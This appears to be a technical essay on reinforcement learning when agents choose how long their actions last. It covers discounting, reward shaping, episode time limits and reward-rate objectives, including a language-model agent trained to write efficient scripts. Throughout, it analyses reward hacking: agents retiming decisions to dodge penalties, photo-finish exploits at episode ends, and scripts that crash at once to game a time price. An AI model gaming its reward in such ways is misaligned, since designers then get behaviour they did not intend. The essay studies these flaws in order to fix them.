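| 2 s | 2.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

An agent that picks its own intervals would choose long ones under the usual return and short ones under the corrected return. For a constant penalty, both preferences reverse. De Asis and Sutton designed the correction for intervals that vary by accident, and it makes the estimate more accurate in that case. When the agent chooses the intervals, however, the correction replaces one incentive with the opposite one.

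### Adding up reward between decisions

To remove the incentive altogether, the designer has to record the reward throughout each interval, including the part the agent doesn't observe, and add any lump-sum rewards for events during it. The score is then the integral of the reward, which is the same wherever the decision points fall. The agent that samples the sine wave at its peaks would get 0.16, the same score as the other agents.

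Semi-Markov models and options already define reward this way, as De Asis and Sutton point out, but they assume that something measures the reward more often than the agent makes decisions. A simulator can easily do this by adding up the reward at every internal step and giving the agent the sum at the next decision point. The servo simulator, for example, takes about 400 internal steps in a 40-millisecond interval. These steps are also samples, but the agent does not control when they happen.

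A real robot may not have measurements from between decisions to add up. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a walking robot for reinforcement learning research, describes a control loop that sends a motor command, waits and then reads the sensors once. The loop adjusts the wait in every cycle to keep the cycles evenly timed, so the delay between an action and its observed result varies. If a reading arrives only once per decision, software can't recover what happened in between.

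A sensor that keeps a running total sometimes solves the problem. A car's speedometer shows the speed at one moment, but its odometer adds up distance continuously, so the difference between two odometer readings is exact however long the driver waits between them. An electricity meter does the same for energy. The agent gains nothing by choosing when to read such a total. However, there may be no such counter for how closely an arm followed its target or how safely a vehicle kept its distance.

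### Readings the agent can't predict

If continuous measurement is impossible, the designer can still prevent the agent from choosing when reward is measured. In *Framework for IP Performance Metrics*, Paxson and colleagues (1998) warn of a similar problem in computer networks, where a component can manipulate measurements taken at regular intervals by behaving differently just when the next one is due. They recommend Poisson sampling, in which the gaps between measurements are random and follow an exponential distribution. The chance of a measurement in the next instant is then the same however long it has been since the last one, so the timing of the next one is unpredictable.

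A separate timer for measuring reward would trigger λ readings per second on average, and each reading r would add r/λ to the score. The expected total would then equal the integral of the reward, whatever decision points the agent chose, but the actual total would be noisy. For the sine wave over 10.25 seconds, one reading per second on average gives an expected total of 0.16 with a standard deviation of about 2.3. With 100 readings per second, the standard deviation falls to about 0.23, but a sensor that fast might as well add up the reward directly.

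The random gaps also need the right distribution. *Scheduler Vulnerabilities and Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2011) studies customers who avoid paying for processor time on shared computers, where the system bills whichever program is running when it takes a sample. One proposed fix takes a sample at a random moment in every 10-millisecond interval and charges the program running at that moment for the full 10 milliseconds. This fails if a program can detect when it has been sampled. If a program runs for the first 5 milliseconds without being sampled, the sample must fall in the last 5, so the program can stop running for those 5 and avoid the charge for all 10. The paper's most direct solution is to measure how long each program runs with a precise clock, which is equivalent to integrating the reward.

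Independent readings also require a sensor that works between the agent's decisions. If the hardware takes readings only at decision points, an external process would have to set those points. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-Time Episodic MDPs with Poisson Decision Epochs* (2026) analyses learning in such a model, where a Poisson process outside the agent's control determines when it may act. The agent can't pick moments when the reward is high, but it also can't act more often when somebody pushes it or less often when nothing is happening.

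## Discounting per decision and discounting per second

Recording reward continuously measures how much an agent collects, but doesn't determine how much weight each reward gets in the total. If the weight shrinks by a fixed factor γ at every decision, an agent that controls when it makes decisions also controls how quickly its rewards are discounted over time.

With per-decision discounting at γ = 0.99, a reward or penalty is multiplied by 0.99 for every decision the agent makes before receiving it. In a constructed example, a robot is rolling towards a wall and will hit it in one second, for a penalty of 100 points. If the robot makes one decision before the impact, the penalty counts as 99. If it makes 100 decisions of a hundredth of a second each, the penalty counts as 100 × 0.99^100, or about 36.6, even though the collision is just as bad.

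Rewards create the opposite incentive, to take fewer and longer actions. Suppose the robot can earn 10 points at a place 100 seconds away or 6 points at a place 10 seconds away. If every action lasts one second, the far reward counts as 3.66 and the near one as 5.43, so the robot goes for the near one. If the robot can make the long trip as a single action, the far reward counts as 9.9, so the robot goes for that one instead.

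| Event | Decisions before it | Value at 0.99 per decision | Value at 0.99 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100 after 1 s | 1 | −99 | −99 |
| Cost of 100 after 1 s | 100 | −36.6 | −99 |
| Reward of 10 after 100 s | 100 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Reward of 10 after 100 s | 1 | 9.9 | 3.66 |
| Reward of 6 after 10 s | 10 | 5.43 | 5.43 |

If the designer wants a discount of 0.99 per second, making the long trip in one action instead of 100 is a pure exploit, because the trip is the same either way. Choosing the long trip over the short one is a mixed exploit.

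The mistake grows if the robot can start again after each trip. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019) distinguishes a worker who can do only one job a day, however short, from one who can start the next job as soon as the last is finished. A robot in the second worker's situation earns 0.6 points per second from the short trip and 0.1 from the long one. With discounting per second, repeating the short trip forever is worth 56.7 points and repeating the long one is worth 5.8. With discounting per decision, repeating the long trip as a single action is worth 990.

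*Per-Decision Option Discounting* (Harutyunyan, Vrancx and colleagues, 2019) notes that a discount factor of γ gives an agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If each decision counts as one step, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 decisions, which lasts one second if each decision takes a hundredth of a second and almost three hours if each takes 100 seconds. An agent that chooses how long its actions last can therefore reduce the weight of later penalties by taking many short actions before them, and preserve the weight of later rewards by taking a few long ones.

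### The Bellman equation with durations

The standard Bellman equation says that the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

V(s) = max over a of E[ R + γV(s′) ]

The semi-Markov version replaces γ with a factor that depends on how long the action took:

V(s) = max over a of E[ R + e^(−βδ) V(s′) ]

As before, R is the reward during the action, discounted back to its start. If reward flows at a constant rate r, then R = r(1 − e^(−βδ))/β. Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, turned this equation into a version of Q-learning. After each action, the agent measures δ and moves its estimate a little towards the observed result:

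Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ R + e^(−βδ) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where α is the learning rate. A program written for equal time steps has the constant γ where e^(−βδ) belongs. If somebody adds variable durations and forgets to change it, the program still runs, but it now discounts per decision.

Bradtke and Duff tried their method on a system with two queues, where the agent sends each arriving customer to one of them. When the servers are equally fast, the best rule is to send each customer to the shorter queue. The agent moved slowly towards that rule over 150,000 updates. Customers arrived at random and the agent decided only when one arrived, so it had no control over timing to exploit.

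For actions that last a whole number of steps N, the discount factor is γ^N, as in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. The equation averages this factor over the possible durations, and using the average duration instead gives the wrong answer. Suppose a trip takes 10 or 190 seconds with equal probability. At 0.99 per second, the reward at the end has an average weight of 0.53, compared with 0.37 for a trip that always takes 100 seconds. An agent that discounts per second therefore prefers an unpredictable arrival time to a predictable one with the same average, which a designer who values punctuality may not want.

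Karimi and colleagues remark that a policy that picks its own durations in effect decides the discount factor. This is true of the factor at each decision, but the factors multiply to e^(−βt) by time t, so the policy can't change the weight of an event at a given moment.

### Why the discount has to be exponential

Other formulas also give longer actions a heavier discount, but only the exponential one is unaffected by splitting. Let D(δ) be the factor that an action of length δ applies to everything after it. An agent can hold a command for a + b seconds, or hold it for a seconds and then choose it again for b seconds. Later rewards get the weight D(a + b) in the first case and D(a)D(b) in the second. If splitting is to make no difference, then for all durations a and b

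D(a + b) = D(a)D(b)

A discount per decision sets D = γ for every duration, so the condition becomes γ = γ², which holds only if γ is 0 or 1.

To find the formulas that do work, leave aside the case where D is zero and write γ for D(1), the factor for one second. Two half-seconds make a second, so D(½) × D(½) = γ and D(½) must be the square root of γ. In the same way, the factor for 1/n of a second is γ^(1/n), and m such pieces give γ^(m/n). This fixes D for every fraction. Every other duration has fractions as close to it as one likes on both sides, and D should never rise as the duration grows, so the remaining values have no freedom either. The result is

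D(δ) = γ^δ = e^(−βδ), with β = −ln γ

The designer can choose how fast the weight shrinks, or keep it constant, but cannot choose the shape of the curve. For a discount factor of 0.99 per second, β is about 0.01005.

This rules out some otherwise reasonable curves. Psychologists often describe human impatience with the hyperbolic discount 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. As a factor for each action, it fails the test, because

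D(a)D(b) = 1/(1 + k(a + b) + k²ab)

is smaller than D(a + b). With k = 1 per second, one action of two seconds leaves a third of the value of a later reward, two actions of one second leave a quarter, and twenty actions of a tenth of a second leave about 15%. An agent would merge actions before a reward and split them before a cost, as it would with a discount per decision.

Splitting does not affect hyperbolic discounting if the designer measures t from one fixed starting moment, because an event's weight then depends only on when it happens. The agent must then know how much time has passed since the start. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that with k = 1 a one-step delay halves an event's weight at the start but reduces it by only one eleventh nine steps later. The best choice in the same state can therefore differ between early and late. Their policies,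 which take elapsed time into account, did better on Atari games than an earlier hyperbolic method that ignored it.

If the clock restarts at every decision instead, the agent can change its mind while it waits. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but who, 30 days later, would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. With k = 1 per day, the $110 is initially worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23, but on day 30 they are worth 55 and 100. An agent that decides every day therefore takes the $100. An agent that began a 31-day action on day 0 has no decision point on day 30, so it gets the $110. The timing of the agent's decisions affects how much it receives, even though the offers stay the same.

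Lattimore and Hutter prove that among discounts that restart in this way, only the exponential never causes such reversals, extending a 1955 result by the economist Robert Strotz. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states the same equivalence. Lattimore and Hutter's condition is that an agent keeps to its plans, and the splitting condition is that its score doesn't depend on how it divides up time, but both require an exponential discount.

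A designer may still have a good reason to use a hyperbolic curve. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) discusses interpreting the discount as the probability that the task has not yet ended. Suppose a machine has a constant but unknown risk of breaking down. If the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the probability that the machine is still running at time t is the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt). The longer the machine runs, the lower its risk probably is, so the agent should become more patient as time passes, and restarting the curve at each decision would be a mistake. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) also derives discounts from hazards, and treats hyperbolic discounting as a possible result of the structure of rewards and risks, not of a fixed preference. A designer can apply this reasoning by simulating the breakdowns,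 with the risk set per unit of clock time, and leaving out the discount.

### Discounting per decision on purpose

As an improvement on ordinary discounting, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed letting the designer discount between options once per decision. Ordinary discounting multiplies the rewards that follow a 100-step option by γ^100, however few decisions the agent makes. They argued that this defeats much of the purpose of planning with options, which is to look further ahead.

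The test used a grid with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 2. As the grid grew, agents with the ordinary discount did worse, because the discount shrank the value of the distant goal. Agents that discounted only once per decision between options did equally well at every size. The method can also make learning easier, since the random length of an option no longer adds noise to the estimated value of what follows.

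These results are consistent with the constructed example because the researchers judged the finished policies with a discount of 1 − 10^(−8) per step. At that discount, a longer walk barely reduced the return, so preferring the distant goal was right. The agents also had a fixed set of options and couldn't design slower or faster ones. If an agent could choose between a quick route and a slow route to the same goal, each as one option, it would have no reason to take the quick one under a discount that ignores duration.

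Harutyunyan and colleagues also show that discounting once per option gives exactly the same values as ordinary discounting if each option has a suitable factor that depends on where it starts and ends. A designer who cares about elapsed time can therefore still discount once per decision, as long as the factor reflects how long each option lasts.

### Shaping rewards

Shaping rewards, such as the points for targets in CoastRunners, can also introduce a discount into an objective. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the similar example of a soccer-playing agent that might learn to touch the ball repeatedly.

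Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential Φ(s), for instance a higher number nearer the goal, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Without a discount, the gains and losses around any closed loop cancel, which according to *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) was the original motivation. With a discount, they cancel because each potential appears twice: as γΦ at the end of one step and as −Φ at the start of the next, which the return multiplies by a further γ.

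The cancellation fails if the shaping formula and the return use different discounts. In a hypothetical example, a robot's depot has potential 0 and a building site has potential 10. One action takes the robot from the depot to the site in 100 seconds, and another takes it back. The designer discounts the return at 0.99 per second, but the shaping formula still uses 0.99 per decision.

| | Shaping with 0.99 per decision | Shaping with 0.99 per second |
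|---|---|---|
| Outward leg | 0.99 × 10 − 0 = 9.9 | 0.366 × 10 − 0 = 3.66 |
| Return leg, at its start | 0.99 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |
| Return leg, discounted by 100 s | −3.66 | −3.66 |
| Total for the loop | 6.24 | 0 |

The robot earns 6.24 points for driving to the site and back without doing any work. If the return leg also takes 100 seconds, driving back and forth forever is worth about 7.2 points, so the robot would turn down a job worth 7 points.

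Slow outward legs make the fault worse. The agent gains 0.86 points from a ten-second leg but nothing from a one-second leg, because one decision and one second then carry the same discount. A designer who tests the formula only with one-second actions will not notice the fault.

The remedy is to use the duration in the exponent:

F = e^(−βδ)Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the equivalent formula for manoeuvres that last several time steps, such as overtaking. They note that it equals the discounted sum of the shaping terms for the manoeuvre's individual steps, so the agent gains nothing by splitting or merging manoeuvres.

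Even the correct formula can leave something over when an episode ends. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) limits the 1999 guarantee to tasks that go on forever or finish in an absorbing state, one the agent can never leave. If an episode stops after T seconds in some other state, the shaping terms add up to

e^(−βT)Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

A robot that drives to the site and is still there when the episode ends after 100 seconds keeps 3.66 points, whether or not it has built anything. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) discusses this extra term and a repair by Grzes (2017), which adjusts the potential at the end of the episode. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, only the potential of the first state remains, which the agent can't influence.

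### Putting off costs

With a discount per second, an agent can still shrink a penalty by delaying it, but not by making more decisions before it arrives. At 0.99 per second, a 100-point penalty for a collision counts as 99 points if the collision happens in one second and 54.7 if it happens in a minute. If the robot brakes and delays the collision from one second to a minute, its score rises by about 44 points.

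Delaying the collision is not a timing exploit if the designer's own objective has the same discount. The collision really happens later, and the discount makes later penalties count for less. No retiming could produce the gain, because the robot has to change what happens in the environment.

Discounting per second may still produce behavior the designer dislikes. Tannira and Bettencourt derive a general rule for when to take a reward, which is to wait while it grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. With a cost, the agent benefits from delay for as long as the cost grows more slowly than the discount rate. Suppose a repair costs 100 points now and the cost grows by 0.5% per second. At a discount rate of about 1% per second, the agent never orders the repair. After ten minutes the cost has reached about 2,000 points, but discounted back to the start it counts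 as only about 5.

If that is unacceptable, the discount rate is too high for the task, and changing how the agent divides up time won't help. Choosing β in units of clock time at least makes the size of the discount easy to see. If discounting is meant to reflect an interest rate of 5% a year, β should be about 1.5 billionths per second, millions of times smaller than in these examples.

### Time limits and the end of an episode

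Training usually consists of many episodes with a time limit, after which the environment resets. If training ignores rewards and penalties after the limit, a robot that delays its collision by a minute in a 60-second episode receives a penalty of 0 instead of 54.7.

An agent can also manipulate the episode limit if the limit counts decisions. Suppose an episode ends after 1,000 decisions and a robot earns 1 point for every second it stays upright. It can earn 1,000 points with one-second actions, but only 10 with actions of a hundredth of a second. If the robot instead loses 1 point per second until it finishes a task, the incentive reverses. It can take 1,000 of the shorter actions and end the episode after ten seconds with the task undone. A limit in seconds prevents the robot from choosing when the episode ends, as long as the designer also penalizes the part of an unfinished action that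 falls before the limit.

With a time limit in seconds, the agent still has an incentive to behave differently near the end. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks with a real deadline from tasks where the limit is only a training convenience. They argue that when the deadline is real, the agent should be able to observe how much time is left, because the best action depends on it.

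The paper's simplest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it receives a reward of -1 at every further step. The best policy is to stay until the last step and then jump, for a total reward of 1. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't tell which step is last, so the best it can do is stay and earn nothing.

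Something similar happened with the simulated one-legged robot Hopper, in episodes of 300 steps, or about 2.4 seconds. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This gained it some distance, but it would have fallen over if the episode had continued. That is good technique in a real race of that length, but if the designer wants a robot that keeps hopping, the agent has exploited the length of the trial, as Sims's falling creatures did, rather than the timing of its own actions.

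Hiding the clock stopped the photo finish in this experiment, but it is a poor remedy. An agent that can't see the time learns a misleading average, because the same state is sometimes followed by more reward and sometimes by the end of the episode. Pardo and colleagues compared agents with and without the remaining time as an input on 19 simulated control tasks. The agents that could see it did clearly better on several tasks, especially without a discount. An agent may also infer the time from other clues, such as how far it has travelled. If it can choose an option that waits nine steps and then jumps, it can solve the two-state problem with a ten-step limit without seeing a clock.

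When the limit is only a training convenience, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the discounted estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued. The agent then gains little by falling at the end, because a robot on the ground would earn little further reward. In an earlier version of the paper, they trained Hopper on episodes of 200 steps and tested it for up to a million. With the correction, 7 of 40 training runs produced a robot that was still hopping at the end, after more than two hours of simulated time. Without it, the best robot lasted 7,238 steps, or about a minute. The correction depends on good value estimates, which may explain why most robots trained with it still didn't last the full million steps.

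A designer might instead avoid a fixed end by having the agent always look the same distance ahead. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which this fails. At each step, an agent can stop and collect a reward or wait one step for a slightly larger one, with the reward rising from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one always plans to wait once and then stop. It makes the same plan again at every step, so it waits forever and collects nothing. An agent with an exponential discount eventually stops, because the reward grows ever more slowly while the discount stays the same. An agent with a fixed end date also keeps to its plan. Lattimore and Hutter add that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead seldom have this problem, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

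## Maximising reward per unit of time

The reward rate needs neither a discount nor a deadline, because it counts every reward in full, however late it comes. Over n decisions, it is

ρ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ)

where rᵢ and δᵢ are the reward and duration of decision i, and n grows without limit.

If the designer records reward continuously and the agent can't influence the clock, splitting or merging decisions changes the number of decisions but not the total reward or total time, so the reward rate stays the same. An agent that works for a fixed time also collects the most reward by maximising the rate, because its total is the rate multiplied by that time. However, the effect of a one-off event on the rate shrinks towards zero as the time grows. A single 100-point penalty for a collision lowers the rate by 1 point per second over 100 seconds, but by only 0.0001 points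 per second over a million seconds. The rate therefore suits repeated work better than tasks in which one accident matters.

Reward per decision and the mean of each attempt's reward rate are easy to compute by mistake in place of overall reward per unit of time. An agent that controls its timing can exploit both.

### Reward per decision

In *Deep R-Learning for Continual Area Sweeping*, Shah, Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained a simulated robot to patrol a building and notice changes, such as a bottle left on a desk. At each decision, the robot picks a place on the map and drives there by the shortest path, detecting changes along the way. The aim is to detect as many changes per second as possible. But the usual average-reward formula divides by the number of decisions, so with one point per detection it maximises detections per decision. Because drives differ in length, the two aims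 are not even approximately the same.

Suppose a tour of the whole floor takes 60 seconds and finds 6 changes, while a look into the kitchen takes 4 seconds and finds 1, and the robot can repeat either indefinitely. The tour finds more changes per decision (6 against 1) but fewer per second (0.1 against 0.25). A robot trained to maximise detections per decision would keep touring, which is a mixed exploit. It could also use a pure exploit by making the same tour in one long drive instead of six short ones, which would raise its score from 1 per decision to 6.

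Shah and colleagues kept the formula and changed the reward. Let φₙ be the total number of detections after n decisions and tₙ the time that has passed. The reward for the next decision is

(n + 1)φₙ₊₁/tₙ₊₁ − nφₙ/tₙ

When the formula adds up these rewards, each term cancels with part of the next, and only nφₙ/tₙ remains. Dividing by n leaves φₙ/tₙ, the number of detections per second. φ has to be the running total of detections. If it counted only those in the latest decision, φₙ/tₙ would shrink towards zero as time passed.

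In simulation, the resulting agent clearly outperformed an earlier greedy method when changes didn't follow the pattern the greedy method assumed. The two methods differed in much more than their reward, so the comparison doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

### The mean of each attempt's own rate

Training programs often score one attempt at a time, so a designer who wants efficient attempts might divide each attempt's reward by its duration and average the results. For example, one agent might earn 10 points in 10 seconds on every attempt, while another alternates between attempts that earn 1 point in 0.1 seconds and attempts that earn nothing in 20 seconds.

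| | Steady agent | Alternating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of two successive attempts | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0 |
| Mean of these rates | 1 | 5 |
| Total reward | 20 | 1 |
| Total time | 20 s | 20.1 s |
| Reward rate | 1 | 0.05 |

The alternating agent scores five times as high while earning about a twentieth as much, because the mean gives its tenth of a second of success the same weight as its 20 seconds of failure. Weighting each attempt's rate, r/δ, by its duration, δ, corrects this. Each product δ × (r/δ) equals the attempt's reward, r, so the weighted mean is again total reward divided by total time.

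An agent that chooses its own decision points can raise its mean rate without a lucky attempt. Suppose the steady agent receives its 10 points at the end of the 10 seconds. If it splits that time into one decision lasting 9.9 seconds and another lasting 0.1, their rates are 0 and 100 points per second, and the mean rises from 1 to 50 even though the agent earns the same reward in the same time.

Biologists who study how animals forage make the same distinction. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* calls total gain over total cost the "ratio of expectations" and the mean of the separate ratios the "expectation of ratios". It notes that the second is not optimal in theory but may be closer to what animals maximise.

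A related mistake is to leave out some of the time when calculating a rate. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, an experiment with starlings, compares the amount of food behind each coloured key with the delay between the bird's choice and the food, but points out that this ratio is not the bird's real rate of intake because the bird also spends time between choices. For example, 1 unit of food after 2 seconds and 5 units after 10 seconds both give 0.5 units per second. If the bird also waits 30 seconds before each new choice, the real rates are about 0.03 and 0.125 units per second. A designer makes the same kind of mistake by counting the time a program takes to run but not the time the agent takes to write it.

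### A price for time

Total reward over total time is hard to maximise directly, because no single action has a score of its own that the agent can add up. A short piece of algebra solves this. Let ρ* be the highest rate that any policy achieves. Then for every policy

E[r] / E[δ] ≤ ρ*, and therefore E[r] − ρ*E[δ] ≤ 0

where E[r] and E[δ] are the policy's average reward and average duration per decision. Only a policy that achieves ρ* reaches zero, so the agent can maximise the average of r − ρ*δ instead. This is the relative reward. It charges each action for the amount the agent could have earned in the same time by doing its best.

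The charge of 0.58 points a minute that kept the inspection robot careful was a price of this kind.

The designer needs ρ* to set the penalty per unit of time, but has to find the best policy to know ρ*. Werner Dinkelbach published a way to solve this problem in 1967. The designer starts with any penalty, finds the policy with the highest relative reward under it, measures that policy's actual reward rate, and uses that rate as the next penalty. *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) includes a test problem whose four main actions illustrate the procedure. If these were the only choices and the first penalty were zero, it would run as follows.

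| Price per second | 0.50 in 1 s | 0.57 in 1.2 s | 0.90 in 3 s | 0.21 in 0.6 s | Rate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | **0.90** | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.21** | 0 | 0.03 | 0.475 |
| 0.475 | **0.025** | 0 | −0.525 | −0.075 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | **0** | −0.03 | −0.60 | −0.09 | 0.50 |

When there is no penalty for time, the procedure chooses the slow action with the largest reward. As the penalty rises, the procedure chooses faster actions, and it stops when the chosen action's relative reward is zero.

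Each new price is the previous winner's rate, so it can't exceed ρ*. If the price is below ρ*, at least one policy has a positive relative reward, so the winner does too, and its rate must be higher than the price. The price therefore keeps rising until it reaches ρ*, which takes finitely many rounds if the number of policies is finite. If the first price is too high, the first winner may be a poor policy, but the second price will be at most ρ*. For the inspection robot, a first price of 2 points a minute selects quick inspection, which earns −0.083 points a minute. At that second price, careful inspection wins, and the third price is 0.58.

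Each round is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because relative rewards add up across decisions. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same transformation to the Sharpe ratio, a financial measure of extra return per unit of risk, and shows that the ratios from successive rounds rise to the best one.

Always taking the action with the highest rate of its own can lower the agent's overall rate. In one situation that Tian and Yang included, the agent can earn 1.8 points in 2 seconds or 1 point in 1 second, so the quick action has the higher rate, 1 against 0.9. This is one of four equally likely situations, and the best the agent can do in the other three combined is about 1.25 points in 2.35 seconds. Across all four, the agent earns 3.05 points in 4.35 seconds with the slow action, a rate of 0.70, and 2.25 points in 3.35 seconds with the quick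 one, a rate of 0.67. The slow action is better because its extra second earns 0.8 points, which is more than the agent earns per second on average.

The reward that Shah and colleagues constructed turns out to be a relative reward as well. After many decisions, a drive that takes δ seconds and finds d changes earns approximately

ρ + (d − ρδ)/D

where ρ is the rate so far and D is the average duration of a drive. Since ρ and D hardly change by then, the robot ranks its drives by d − ρδ.

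### Learning the best rate

When actions also affect the next state, relative reward takes the place of reward in the Bellman equation, and no discount is necessary:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) − ρ·t(s, a) + E[ max over a′ of q(s′, a′) ]

Here r(s, a) and t(s, a) are the average reward and average duration of action a in state s. Yu and colleagues studied a form of Q-learning that solves this equation from experience, without knowing the averages in advance. After an action that earns R and leads to state s′, it makes the update

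Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ (R + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)) / T(s, a) − f(Q) ]

where T(s, a) is the current estimate of the action's average duration and f(Q) is the current estimate of the best rate. The function f can be as simple as the largest value in the table. The Bellman equation still holds if every value rises by the same amount, and the algorithm uses this freedom to shift the whole table until f(Q) equals the best rate.

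The algorithm divides by the average duration rather than the one it just observed. Dividing by each observed duration would mean averaging ratios, and a few very short actions could dominate the estimate.

Yu and colleagues prove that, with probability one, f(Q) converges to the best achievable rate. They also show that after enough updates any policy that always picks an action with the highest value is optimal. The proof rests on several assumptions:

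- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Durations meet the usual condition for SMDPs, that every action has some chance of lasting longer than a fixed time ε above zero.
- Durations and rewards have finite variance. The condition on durations can be dropped if the algorithm estimates each average duration by a plain sample mean.
- The process is "weakly communicating". Apart from states that the agent is bound to leave for good, some policy leads from any state to any other.
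- The algorithm keeps updating every pair of state and action, in balanced proportions and with suitably shrinking steps.

The fourth assumption excludes a robot that can break beyond repair, because its best reward rate would depend on whether it had already broken. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) had proved convergence for ordinary MDPs and for agents that choose among options. The later paper allows a much wider choice of f and gives stricter conditions under which the values settle on a single solution.

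These results apply to values stored in tables, not to neural networks. They also assume that the clock measures time correctly. If an agent can slow the clock, the algorithm will converge to the best reward rate as measured by the slowed clock.

### Training a language model to write efficient scripts

Tian and Yang applied the reward rate to language models that write machine-learning code. Their agent, a small model named Qwen3.5-4B, worked on 22 data-science competitions from the benchmark MLE-Bench. The training system ran each script the model wrote, recorded its score s and running time δ, and calculated the relative reward s − ρ̂δ, where ρ̂ is an estimate of the reward rate. A standard algorithm, PPO, then made scripts with high relative reward more likely. The system also stored the scripts, ranked them by relative reward, and gave the model the best ones, with their scores and times,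 to improve on.

The system estimated the reward rate ρ̂ from scripts that had already run. It fitted a statistical model to their accumulated rewards and times, drew 1,000 simulated batches from the model, and divided each batch's total reward by its total time, which is the correct ratio. It then set ρ̂ to the 95th percentile of these ratios. This percentile is deliberately high, presumably because ρ̂ should reflect the agent's best choices rather than its average ones.

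An earlier algorithm by György, Kocsis and colleagues (2007) instead used an estimate that was very likely below the best rate. It also had to compare every possible policy, and there are 923,521 policies with 31 actions and four situations. In simulations of 30,000 decisions, Tian and Yang's method avoided this search and lost about as much reward as the earlier algorithm, or less.

They also proved that small errors in the price do limited harm in a simplified setting where actions don't affect later situations. If each estimate is within about 10% of the current best policy's rate, the price eventually stays at most 10% above ρ*. How far it can fall below ρ* depends on the ratio between the longest and shortest action durations. With a ratio of two, the price ends up at most about 18% too low, but with a ratio of eleven, the theorem gives no useful lower limit. Scripts on MLE-Bench could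 take from 0.1 to 600 seconds, a ratio of 6,000.

With equal time budgets, the agent's average score was 19.2% higher than that of an agent the researchers trained on scores alone, leaving out the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements. In a competition to identify who wrote horror stories, the agent trained on scores alone wrote a script that built a large set of decision trees in 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The other agent's script used word counts and a simpler model, took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469.

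The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a prediction error, or loss, of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The agent proposed changes, and a larger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, wrote them into the code. The comparison agent's reward was based on the time to reach the target, with credit for going further below it. At the final time budget, the agent trained on relative reward got 85.7% further below the target than the comparison agent. If the comparison agent had reached a loss of 3.270, for example, the other would have reached about 3.261. The two rewards also differed in how much a lower loss counted relative to time, so the gain may not come entirely from using the reward rate.

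The reward rate is not obviously the right objective for this kind of work, because it assumes that rewards add up. Suppose one script scores 0.7 in 1 second and another scores 0.95 in 100 seconds. Their rates are 0.7 and 0.0095 points per second, so an agent that maximises the rate writes the first script over and over. Somebody who needs one good classifier would rather wait 100 seconds for the second. Training included a bonus of 0.5 for a script that beat every stored score, but an agent that can earn 0.7 points per second loses more than that by spending even one extra second to get the bonus. The higher average scores suggest that the agent mostly avoided this problem in the experiments, probably because many scripts could become faster and better at the same time.

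### When failing at once pays

A script that crashes scores 0, so its relative reward is −ρ̂δ, which is highest when the script crashes immediately. Tian and Yang overstated this when they concluded that a script that fails on its first line would beat every honest attempt. Suppose the best available script is an honest one that scores 0.8 in 10 seconds, so the true best rate is 0.08. The crash counts as 0.1 seconds, the shortest time that the training system records. If ρ̂ equals the true best rate, the honest script's relative reward is 0, which is higher than the crash's −0.008.

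| | Honest script | Immediate crash |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reward at the true rate, 0.08 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Relative reward at an overestimate, 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| Attempts in 1,000 seconds | 100 | 10,000 |
| Total over 1,000 seconds at 0.1 | −20 | −100 |

At the true reward rate, the honest script scores slightly higher than the crashing agent. At an estimated rate of 0.1 it scores lower, but only because the comparison is between single attempts. Over 1,000 seconds the crashing agent makes 10,000 attempts, and its small losses add up to more than the honest script's. In general, a policy's total relative reward over T seconds is (ρ − ρ̂)T, where ρ is the policy's actual rate and ρ̂ is the estimated rate. An error in ρ̂ shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays correct. The exploit therefore works only if the rate is overestimated and the designer totals the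 score per attempt instead of over a fixed period of clock time.

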